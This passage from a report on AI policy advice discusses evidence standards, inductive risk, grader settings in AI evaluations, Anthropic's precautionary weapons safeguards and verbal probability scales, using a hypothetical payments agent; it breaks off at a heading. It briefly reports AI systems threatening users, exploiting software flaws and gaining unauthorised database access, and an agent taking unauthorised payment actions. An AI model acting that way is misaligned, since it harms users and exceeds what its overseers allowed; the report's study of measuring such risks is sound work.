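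Supporters of "evidence-based" AI policy have generally wanted more proof before governments act. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047. He and several members of Congress objected that it addressed future risks nobody had observed. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. Seventeen researchers, some of whom later worked on the California report, were more moderate, asking for a high standard of evidence only where a policy is "highly committal".

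There is a good case for this. Rules written for imagined harms may miss the real ones and be difficult to repeal. Restrictions also harm people, such as the pensioner whose payment is late because the agent is still switched off. HSE notes that decisions based on worst cases can systematically overestimate risks, alarm the public and cost far more than the benefits justify.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant had threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure, and unprecedented ones leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed during launch in 1986, and those successes helped lead engineers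 to neglect warnings. By the calculation used for the 300 test runs, nine successful flights are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%.

They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation, and complain that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that their article did not disclose. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't show that the argument is wrong.

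Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive regulation, which governs what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. A ban on certain uses is substantive, while a duty to register a model, report incidents or commission an outside risk assessment is process regulation. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence.

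The cost-loss rule supports this. If a reporting duty cost £100,000 and would prevent a loss of £500 million, a 0.02% chance of the loss would be enough to justify it. The example overstates the case for the duty, since a report prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it. The costs also add up across the 15 such measures that Casper and colleagues list, although they point out that the largest developers have already promised to do some of the most burdensome ones. They also respond to the worry that paperwork leads to heavier regulation, saying this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers to go further.

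The two sides have moved fairly close together on process rules. Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that generate evidence, and SB 53 is largely such a policy. Singer and colleagues report that AI models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, which partly meets the demand for observed harm. But for weapons that could kill thousands, requiring observed harm would still mean waiting until people had died.

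Substantive rules remain contested because they cost more. HSE becomes stricter as uncertainty grows. It does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as proof that there is none, although it gives some weight to a thorough search that keeps finding nothing. It also warns against "paralysis by analysis", using the need for more information as an excuse to delay a decision. Companies that sign the European Commission's code likewise recognise the role of precaution where the science does not yet allow a complete assessment.

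The minister also has to choose a default for the payments agent. If the agent goes live unless somebody shows that it is unsafe, 300 clean runs are more than enough. If the vendor must first prove, by testing alone, that the error rate is as low as the memo's author assumed, the agent stays off until it has completed 300,000 clean runs.

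## Whether analysis can be kept free of value choices

When 300 clean runs yield an upper bound of 1% on the payments agent's rate of unauthorised action, the bound depends partly on the analyst's choice to accept a 5% chance that a worse agent would produce a clean record. Statisticians usually accept 5%, but the same runs would give a bound of about 0.8% if the analyst accepted 10%, and about 1.5% if the analyst accepted only 1%. At 10,000 payments a month, the upper bound would be 76 unauthorised actions in the first case and 152 in the second. Someone who worried more about unpaid pensioners than about delay might well prefer to accept only 1%.

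The argument from inductive risk is an objection to the whole attempt to separate findings from value choices. According to this objection, advisers must make value choices to reach any finding, so policymakers never receive the facts alone. The philosopher Carl Hempel used "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

### The argument and its premises

The best-known version comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. It runs as follows:

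1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question.

It follows that scientists make value judgments as scientists, not only as citizens or parents. If the argument is sound, it also applies to an adviser who tells a minister that an agent "does not take unauthorised actions".

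Rudner compares two factory tests. Before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, people would want to be very sure. They would settle for much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The cost-loss rule can express the difference in numbers. Let $a$ be the harm from accepting a false claim, $r$ the harm from rejecting a true one, and $p$ the probability that the claim is true. Accepting does less harm on average when

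$$(1-p)\,a < p\,r, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{a}{a+r}.$$

If passing a poisonous batch is as bad as throwing away a good one, a batch should be at least 50% likely to be safe before it passes. If passing a poisonous batch is 999 times as bad, that threshold rises to 99.9%.

Critics of value-free science had often pointed out that scientists choose what to study and have human biases. Rudner thought these arguments weak, because an opponent can reply that choosing a topic comes before the science and that bias is a fault to correct. It is harder to treat the decision that the evidence is sufficient as separate from science, because nobody can reach a conclusion without making it. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had insisted on being, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever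 consciously asked themselves that question.

### Three counts of the same rat livers

A minister can ask for the bound at a different confidence level, but choices that experts make earlier, while producing the data, are much harder to find. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) illustrates this with research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant.

In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats given different doses of dioxin. Regulators relied heavily on its count of liver tumours in females. Pathologists re-examined the slides in 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990, at the request of the paper industry, and each examination gave a different count. The seven pathologists in 1990 used a new classification system that was supposed to make things clearer, but they still disagreed, so they voted and treated agreement among four of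 them as a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after the 1990 recount.

A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, and the public may get too little protection, while calling them all malignant will raise false alarms, and industry may pay for unnecessary rules. Douglas argues that pathologists who can foresee these consequences have to weigh them. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help, because they could not tell which way a mistake would push the result. In this study, though, the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, and most of the borderline growths were in the rats given those doses.

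The slides show that experts had to use judgment, but not that their views on public health or industry influenced it. The pathologists may have seen different things in the slides. Douglas's claim is about what scientists ought to do, and it has limits. Wanting a result to be true is still no evidence for it, and scientists can ignore social consequences in fields where mistakes affect nobody outside the field, such as some basic physics.

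### Reporting probabilities and accepting nothing

One reply is that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) imagines a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs to be surer of the batch than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys, so no single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" can suit them both. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should give both the same probability that the batch is free of active virus and let each decide whether to use it.

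AI evaluators constantly face this problem because many customers use the same model. One department may want it to release payments and another to draft leaflets, so a general verdict that the model is safe will be too lax for the first or too strict for the second. Both departments would find it useful to know the probability of each kind of error.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. To report that a probability is 0.1%, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that it is 0.1%, so the problem returns. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. This is plausible, since a bookmaker can quote odds without first establishing that they are correct. But Jeffrey counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that science doesn't look like this in practice,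 since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them.

Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion by looking at the formats advisers have to use to report their beliefs. Suppose the department's risk form offers only "low", "medium" and "high", and the adviser's belief straddles the line between low and medium. The adviser has to tick one box, and the sensible way to choose is to ask which mistake would be worse. A finer scale reduces the problem, but it doesn't help someone whose belief is "somewhere between 0.01% and 1%", because any single figure would misstate it.

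### Hedging a claim until it is certain

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, points out that advisers have options besides a flat claim or an exact probability. They can give a range, show results under several models, attach a condition ("if we count borderline cases as violations, then..."), or report only that something is possible. If an adviser keeps weakening a claim in this way, it will eventually be as certain as "coal burns", and the remaining chance of error will be too small to need weighing. Betz's concern is that elected institutions, rather than a handful of experts, should set a society's goals.

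Douglas had considered a reply of this kind in a 2009 book, in a passage Betz quotes. She objected that a statement of uncertainty may itself be inaccurate, so somebody has to decide that it is accurate enough. For example, another week's work on a memo due on Friday might move its estimate from 0.1% to 0.3%, and whether to do that work depends on how much harm a wrong figure would cause. Betz responds that a claim can always be weakened until the evidence supports it, and that a full admission of ignorance is well supported.

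But such claims are often useless. Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, suggest that a climate forecast as certain as "coal burns" might have to allow for any temperature change between −5°C and 15°C over the next century. In the payments case, "the agent's error rate lies between 0 and 100%" is certainly true but helps no one. Ward and Creel also cite other philosophers' objections, including that deciding which doubts are "reasonable" requires a value judgment. Hedging more lowers the risk of error but makes a claim less informative, and Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that no formal method can resolve the trade-offs of scientific enquiry.

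Betz is right about some of the claims that ministers receive. "The logs of 300 runs record no unauthorised action" is nearly as certain as "coal burns", at least if someone has checked the logs. But the minister most wants to know whether the risk is low, and Betz's method stops working somewhere between the claim about the logs and "the risk is low".

Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, attack the third premise instead. They argue that scientific standards of evidence are not arbitrary, so social values aren't needed to set them, and that using values this way would invite wishful thinking. They also expect scientific disagreements to be resolved eventually, whereas disagreements about values may not be. This is a reasonable defence of keeping values out of research that can wait for more evidence, but it is less useful to an adviser with a deadline.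 They allow that a narrower version of the argument they criticise may still be a problem for scientific policy advice.

### Choices inside an AI test

Evaluators make choices of this sort long before anyone writes a memo, starting with which harms to test for. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 research records, mostly by title and abstract, and identified only 12 papers that evaluated AI for foreign-policy work. Choosing a topic is not part of the science, as Rudner's opponents would fairly say, but it determines whether a minister's safety assessment covers diplomacy.

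Testers also have to decide when to stop. After two weeks of failing to get dangerous help from a model, they can spend a third week trying or report that they found nothing. By the third premise, they should persist much longer when looking for help with a weapon than when looking for rude replies. In practice, the developer's release date often sets the standard of evidence, probably without anyone comparing the harm of missing a danger with the harm of releasing late.

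Defining a pass involves weighing one kind of failure against another. Pozniak and Sania call defining success in foreign policy "partly a political act", since governments pursue several aims at once. Payments are simpler but still require this weighing. One agent might pay everybody on time but send one payment in a thousand to the wrong supplier, while another makes no such mistakes but holds every doubtful claim for a week. Giving each agent a single score requires deciding how much late payments count against misdirected ones. Fixing the pass mark before the test is valuable because it stops a developer from moving it afterwards, but it doesn't justify the choice of mark.

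Evaluators can make a grader, whether a person or software, strict so that it misses less misconduct or lenient so that it makes fewer false accusations. Suppose an automatic grader reads 10,000 transcripts of an agent's behaviour, of which 100 contain real misconduct. On a strict setting it catches 95 of these but also flags 5% of the innocent transcripts, so the evaluator reports a misconduct rate of 5.9%. On a lenient setting it catches 70 and flags 0.5% of the innocent ones, so the evaluator reports a rate of 1.2% for the same behaviour.

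A reader can undo this choice if the evaluator publishes the grader's error rates. Let $o$ be the reported rate, $t$ the share of real misconduct that the grader catches, and $f$ the share of innocent transcripts that it flags. The true rate is then

$$\frac{o-f}{t-f},$$

which comes to 1% on either setting. The evaluator can estimate $t$ and $f$ by having people label a sample by hand. Those people will meet borderline cases, like the pathologists. If the agent pays an invoice an hour before the approval arrives, for example, one grader may call the payment unauthorised and another may call it early.

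### A threshold treated as crossed

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections that its own policy required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out this ability, as it had for its earlier models, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 had it. It described the step as precautionary and provisional. The protections included filters to block a narrow range of dangerous conversations and tighter security against theft of the model.

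In one of the company's trials, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with access to Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. The trial measured the quality of written plans, so whether better plans would lead to more successful attacks still has to be estimated. How much help counts as "significant" is partly a value choice.

The policy also required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. By the formula for accepting a claim, this rule makes sense when a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm. If it is 99 times as bad, the company should declare the model harmless only when it is more than 99% sure. At 95%, it should apply the protections even though the model is probably harmless. False alarms also do harm, since filters can block legitimate questions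 from biologists and students.

Both sides of the philosophical dispute can cite this case as support. Anthropic chose an action without accepting the hypothesis that the model was dangerous, much as Jeffrey recommended, and its announcement was properly hedged. But "we cannot rule it out" depends on a standard of evidence. If ruling something out required certainty, no capable model would pass. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without the extra protections, so its standard was evidently lower than certainty. Stating the standard as a probability would have let outsiders judge whether it was too strict or too lax, but the announcement did not do so.

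An official who hears that a developer "activated" such protections could easily conclude that tests had shown the model to be dangerous, while one who hears only the word "precautionary" might conclude the opposite. The company did not know whether the model was dangerous and chose to accept the burden of protections that might prove unnecessary. Once those protections are in place, the developer may have less reason to find out. Governments still need the answer, because another developer may release an equally capable model without such protections.

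### Choices a reader can change

The argument from inductive risk probably rules out value-free advice, at least for claims informative enough to act on, but it doesn't make all advice equally partisan. Rudner thought that objectivity lay partly in being precise about the value judgments in an inquiry. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, take a similar view of AI policy analysis. They argue that normative choices are unavoidable but should be "visible, documented, and contestable". Ward and Creel reject Betz's defence of value-free science but still want scientists to hedge many public claims, because a claim that depends on standards few people share is a poor public reason for a policy.

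An adviser cannot list every choice, and a minister would not read the list. The adviser can shorten it by changing each choice in turn and seeing how much the answer changes. Suppose the testers counted a borderline payment as authorised in ten of the 300 runs. Moving from 95% to 99% confidence raises the upper bound on the agent's rate from 1% to 1.5%, while counting those ten payments as unauthorised raises it to about 5.6%, or 560 a month. The confidence level can therefore go in a note, but the definition of "unauthorised" belongs in the memo, with both figures, so that the minister can choose the stricter reading without ordering a new test.

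Some choices cannot be reversed once the results reach the minister. Recalculation cannot show what an extra week of testing would have found, or produce a result for a harm that nobody looked for. Before testing starts, the evaluator therefore has to consult the minister on choices such as how long to test and which harms to look for.

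## Words and numbers for likelihood and confidence

Even a good estimate can be misunderstood when an adviser puts it into words. The memo's author put the chance of a serious incident at about 0.1% a year and wrote "low". A minister who takes "low" to mean one in twenty will misunderstand the estimate, and neither of them will notice.

### The "serious possibility" of 1951

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued an estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. It called an attack "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said his own odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

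Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the board had spent five months agreeing on sentences without agreeing on what they meant. The attack never came, but that does little to show who was right, since an event with a 65% chance often doesn't happen.

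Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to fix the problem with a table. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, then realised that these distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. On the second attempt they started from the numbers and kept five bands.

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
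| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could judge, and allowed no adjectives before it, which ruled out "serious possibility".

Kent saw that even a defined word can mislead. In the table, something with a 30% chance is "improbable", which sounds like a reason to ignore it. But a minister should not ignore a 30% chance that the payments agent would misdirect a month of pensions.

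Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought that a writer on such matters could convey only a general sense, and that "may well" had a flavour worth keeping. Kent accepted one of their points, that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, so a reader may still interpret a carefully chosen word loosely.

### What analysts and officials took the words to mean

In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's essay, Wark reports a survey in which 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon chose a percentage for each expression. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 percentage points of the most common one.

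| Expression | Most common answer (analysts / policy officers) | Share within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 / 90 | 99% / 94% |
| Highly likely | 90 / 80 | 80% / 81% |
| Probably | 75 / 70 | 90% / 86% |
| Unlikely | 20 / 20 | 80% / 79% |
| We believe | 70 / 70 | 55% / 54% |
| Possibly | 50 / 50 | 53% / 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60 / 70 | 49% / 55% |

Respondents largely agreed about "probably" and "unlikely", so Kent's table was close to ordinary usage for those words. They disagreed about "we believe", which advisers often write. Their answers for "serious possibility" ranged from about 25% to 95%. The survey was informal, and Wark suspected that people who disliked putting numbers on words had not replied, so the real disagreement may have been wider.

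One such misunderstanding preceded the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the chiefs told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, had expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy took it as good odds, and the landing went ahead.

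### Three official scales

US intelligence analysts must follow the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive also covers sources and assumptions, but its best-known feature is a seven-band scale of likelihood. British analysts use a similar "probability yardstick". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, has its own scale. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) sets out the version for the IPCC's 2007 report.

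| US Directive 203 | British yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: under 1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: under 10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: under 33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% | Likely: over 66% |
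| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: over 90% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% or more | Virtually certain: over 99% |

American intelligence analysts call an event with a 15% chance "very unlikely", while IPCC reports call it only "unlikely". American and British analysts call a 60% chance "likely", while IPCC reports call it "about as likely as not". AI safety advice draws on people from all these traditions, so an adviser who uses one of the scales has to name it.

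The British scale has gaps between its bands, which avoids arguments about whether 20% is "unlikely" or "highly unlikely" but leaves no term for 22%. It also includes "realistic possibility", a term Kent would have rejected. The IPCC's terms overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Its numbers also do not all mean quite the same thing. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the panel calculates some with frequentist statistics, which concern how often a method would err in repeated use, and others with Bayesian statistics, which express degrees of belief.

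### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event is. Confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind an estimate of that probability are. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) show in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that the two can vary independently. One analyst might give a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election after studying the race closely and finding it even, while another might give the same number because they know nothing about the race. Only the second is likely to change the estimate after reading a few polls.

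Most of the examples below are theirs.

| Likelihood | Confidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | A card from a shuffled pack will not be an ace (12 in 13) |
| Low | High | The card will be an ace (1 in 13) |
| High | Low | In 2007, a secret Syrian reactor was part of a weapons programme |
| Low | Low | A patient has a rare disease, according to a doctor who has run no tests and knows only that few people have it |

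The Syrian case shows why confidence can matter to a decision. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President Bush that the reactor was obviously part of a weapons programme. But analysts could not find the programme's other parts, such as a plant for reprocessing fuel, so Hayden gave the judgment only "low confidence". Bush decided this was too weak a basis for a pre-emptive attack. There was also time to learn more, because the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon.

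"Confidence" has a separate meaning in statistics. The 95% attached to the upper bound from the 300 test runs describes the method of calculation, not anyone's opinion of the evidence. It would still be 95% if the dummy invoices were unrealistic.

Under Directive 203, analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that the agent is unlikely to misdirect payments" may remember "high" and "unlikely" and conclude that the risk is tiny, though the sentence would be true if the risk were 40%. According to a research paper that ODNI released in 2024, the rule arose because senior officials complained that such sentences confused them. In 2013, Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts to separate the two in the President's Daily Brief, and the 2015 directive extended the practice.

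The rule has not ended the confusion, even among professionals. In January 2017, American intelligence agencies reported on Russian interference in the previous year's presidential election. Friedman, Baker and colleagues note that the report included a guide to likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgments. For the judgment that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, it gave only confidence levels, "high" from the CIA and FBI and "moderate" from the National Security Agency. Readers could not tell whether the agencies disagreed about how likely this was or how good the evidence was.

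Combining "almost certainly" with "low confidence" makes sense if the near-certainty comes from background knowledge and there is little evidence about the case itself, as with the doctor and the rare disease. Hayden used roughly this combination when he told Bush about the reactor. The ODNI paper, however, treats it as nonsense, using the example of a forecast that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, followed by "low confidence". An adviser who uses the combination should explain it, because most readers will otherwise assume a mistake.

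Readers may understand confidence better if advisers break it into its parts. Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable experts differ, and how far new information might shift the estimate. They gave 223 military officers and officials at the US National War College three imaginary decisions, including a raid to free hostages. Each description gave a probability, such as 60% or 75%, and varied the three parts of confidence at random. Each part separately affected how participants judged the decisions. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online could also tell the parts apart. The experiments show that people can use these distinctions in a short questionnaire, but they don't show whether busy ministers would use them in a real crisis.

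### The odds that bin Laden was in Abbottabad

In spring 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) draws on published accounts of the advice he received. The leader of the CIA's team put the chance that bin Laden was there as high as 95%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60%. Most other estimates were around 80%, but some were as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that the discussion had produced "not more certainty but more confusion".

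The advisers' figures mixed likelihood with their own doubts, which the president had to separate himself, and nobody gave him a combined estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a decision-maker who finds several estimates equally credible should act on their average, which for 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%. In their reading, Obama instead concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty, which gave too much weight to the low figures. The economist John Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, thinks that Obama's later comments rule this reading out.

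An average depends on the quality of the estimates in it. The lowest figure came from a "red team" whose job was to argue against the others, and the highest came from the person leading the hunt. Leaving both out gives 70%, so the weighting hardly matters in this case. The reasons for the figures mattered more. Morell had seen much the same evidence as the others, but he had also worked on the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons and had become wary of circumstantial evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser note in their later article that this explanation helped to frame Obama's choice. A single number would have left it out, so an adviser should give the combined estimate and then explain why people differ.

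Friedman and Zeckhauser also wanted the president to hear how much the estimate might change within a month. Suppose it is 70%. In one of their invented scenarios, there is a 35% chance of confirming that bin Laden is there, a 15% chance of ruling it out and a 50% chance of learning nothing. Waiting might then be well worthwhile. In another, the agencies have run out of ways to learn more, and the estimate will end the month between 60% and 80%. By April 2011 the real situation was close to the second scenario, and every week of delay gave the occupants another chance to notice that they were being watched. The label "low confidence" would have fitted the evidence, but it might have encouraged the president to wait for information that was not coming.

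### Putting the number beside the word

Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand the IPCC's terms as its authors intend. They recruited 223 volunteers from a university community in Illinois, who read 13 sentences adapted from the 2007 report and gave the probability they thought the authors meant. One group saw only the sentences. A second could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third saw the official numerical range beside each term in the text, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

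Among readers whose text had no numbers, including those who had the table, 53% of best estimates fell outside the IPCC's range. The figure was 41% when the text included numbers. Readers also took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The IPCC defines "very unlikely" as less than 10%, but readers' median estimate was 33% without numbers in the text and still 17% with them.

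A glossary at the back of a safety assessment will therefore do little by itself. Putting numbers in the sentence works better, but many people still misread the terms. *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news summary from FERN, says a later study in 24 countries found a similar pattern. Only 27% of readers understood the terms as the IPCC meant them, compared with 40% when they also had the numbers.

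Readers who were given narrower ranges gave narrower ranges of their own. Budescu (2016) therefore advised the IPCC to let authors narrow the range when the evidence allows, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)", instead of always using the full band.

In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and the psychologists Mandeep Dhami and David Mandel later chose the numerical ranges to fit what people already take the words to mean. Readers understood the resulting scales better than the official ones. Readers have less to learn with such a scale, but it can only be as fine as ordinary language, which has few words for very small chances.

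### How much accuracy words lose

Converting a number to a word would lose information even if every reader knew the scale by heart. To measure how much, Friedman, Baker and colleagues used 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 people had made in a tournament sponsored by American intelligence. The forecasts covered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of the range covered by a verbal term and compared its accuracy before and after rounding.

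They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The table gives the average increase in the score after rounding.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
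|---|---|---|
| Directive 203's seven bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three bands, like low, moderate and high confidence | 12% | 236% |
| Two bands, like "we assess" and its opposite | 31% | 562% |

Superforecasters lost most because their scores were so good that a small error was large in proportion. A few questions also inflated their average loss: on the median question, using two bands made their score 142% worse, while using the directive's bands made it only 1.7% worse. The directive's scale barely worsened most forecasters' scores. The study is a strong argument against "we assess" and a fairly weak one against a well-designed set of seven terms, at least on questions like these. It does not measure the accuracy lost when readers misunderstand the terms.

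### The case against numbers

Many analysts still avoid numbers because they fear false precision. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance apart from "greater conviction". A percentage can look calculated even when it is a hunch, so a minister may trust it more than it deserves.

Making the tournament forecasts less precise made them worse, so the forecasters' distinctions carried information, though about three-quarters of their forecasts were multiples of five percentage points. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested on national security professionals whether numbers mislead the people who use them. Decision-makers given numbers were less willing to support risky actions and keener to gather more information. But participants who had to estimate the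 probabilities themselves were more overconfident when they used numbers, especially the weaker forecasters. Numbers may therefore be more likely to mislead the adviser who produces them than the minister who reads them, and training and a record of past forecasts could help.

People also worry that giving numbers will expose them to blame, though they seldom admit it. An adviser who wrote "0.1%" will look foolish if the agent empties an account in its first month, while one who wrote "low" can claim to have meant something else. Friedman argues in his book *War and Chance* that past intelligence failures do not support this worry. As Heard (2019), a CIA officer writing under a pen name, summarises the argument in a review also titled *War and Chance*, officials have been blamed for failing to engage seriously with uncertainty as often as for being specific. Gray was still troubled in 1977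 that he had not insisted on figures for the Bay of Pigs. Heard finds Friedman's optimism about decision-making close to naive, because policy also depends on rivalries, old commitments and domestic politics, which percentages cannot remove. That is a good reason not to expect too much from numbers, but they are still clearer than "low".

Clear terms don't make forecasts correct either. *Beacon and Warning*, an essay on Kent's career, calls the forecasting record of his office "decidedly mixed". But clear terms let people find out that a forecaster is often wrong, which is perhaps why some forecasters dislike them.

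### Chances below 1%

The low ends of all three official scales are inadequate for catastrophic risks. Directive 203 has no term for probabilities below 1%, such as the memo's 0.1%. An analyst who rounds that up to "remote" puts it in the same band as a 5% chance, and would have to put one in a million there too. The IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" applies below 1%, but it covers everything from nearly 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion. Developers' risk reports use phrases such as "very low", which are not on any of these scales.

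Intelligence agencies can often accept this because few of their readers need to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. But when the possible loss is large, the difference can change the decision. The minister who tolerates a chance of up to 0.4% a year would deploy the agent at 0.1%, but would wait if they had read "remote" in the memo instead and taken it to mean 3%, the middle of that band.

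The tournament offers little guidance on chances this small. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from using numbers were especially large for very rare events. In the published results, this holds for superforecasters. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme estimates into the outermost of seven equal bands made the median question slightly *more* accurate. And hardly any forecasting record could show whether someone can tell 1 in 100 from 1 in a million. If an event has probability $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the average Brier score is

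$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

Forecasting 1% for an event whose real chance is one in a million adds only about 0.0001 to the score, so a few hundred forecasts would not reveal the error.

A scale for AI risk should therefore move in factors of ten, from about 1 in 10 to about 1 in a million, with the number printed beside the term every time. The boundaries should fall between the round numbers people use. If the "1 in 1,000" band runs from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300, the memo's 0.1% is well inside it.

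The number also needs a time period and a scope. A chance of 0.1% a year is about 1% over ten years. If 50 departments each ran such an agent and their incidents were independent, the chance of at least one serious incident would be about 5% a year. The event needs a definition as well. Budescu and colleagues point out that readers may disagree about a forecast of a "large abrupt" change because they disagree about what counts as large. "Serious harm" is ambiguous in the same way, and no probability scale can resolve that.

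At the low end, confidence and likelihood also become hard to keep apart. The memo's 0.1% assumes that the agent takes an unauthorised action once in 100,000 payments. Suppose the adviser is 99% sure of this but sees a 1% chance that the rate is really 1 in 100, which would make a serious incident about 70% likely. The overall chance is then

$$0.99 \times 0.1\% + 0.01 \times 70\% \approx 0.8\%.$$

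Most of the risk now comes from the possibility that the assumption is wrong. At 0.8%, both ministers who disagreed about the size of the loss would wait. To report an overall figure below 0.2%, the adviser would have to be more than 99.8% sure that the assumed rate is right, and 300 test runs are far too few to justify that.

An adviser who cannot be that sure should put the overall estimate first and give 0.1% only as the chance if the assumed rate is right. A separate sentence should explain that confidence is low because the rate is an assumption, and that a month of hand-approved payments could greatly change the estimate.

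## Intelligence standards for separating evidence, assumptions and judgments

The memo's 0.1% depends on an assumed error rate that its author never mentions. American intelligence agencies made the same kind of mistake about Iraq in 2002, on a much larger scale. Their analysts now work under standards that are largely a response to it.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

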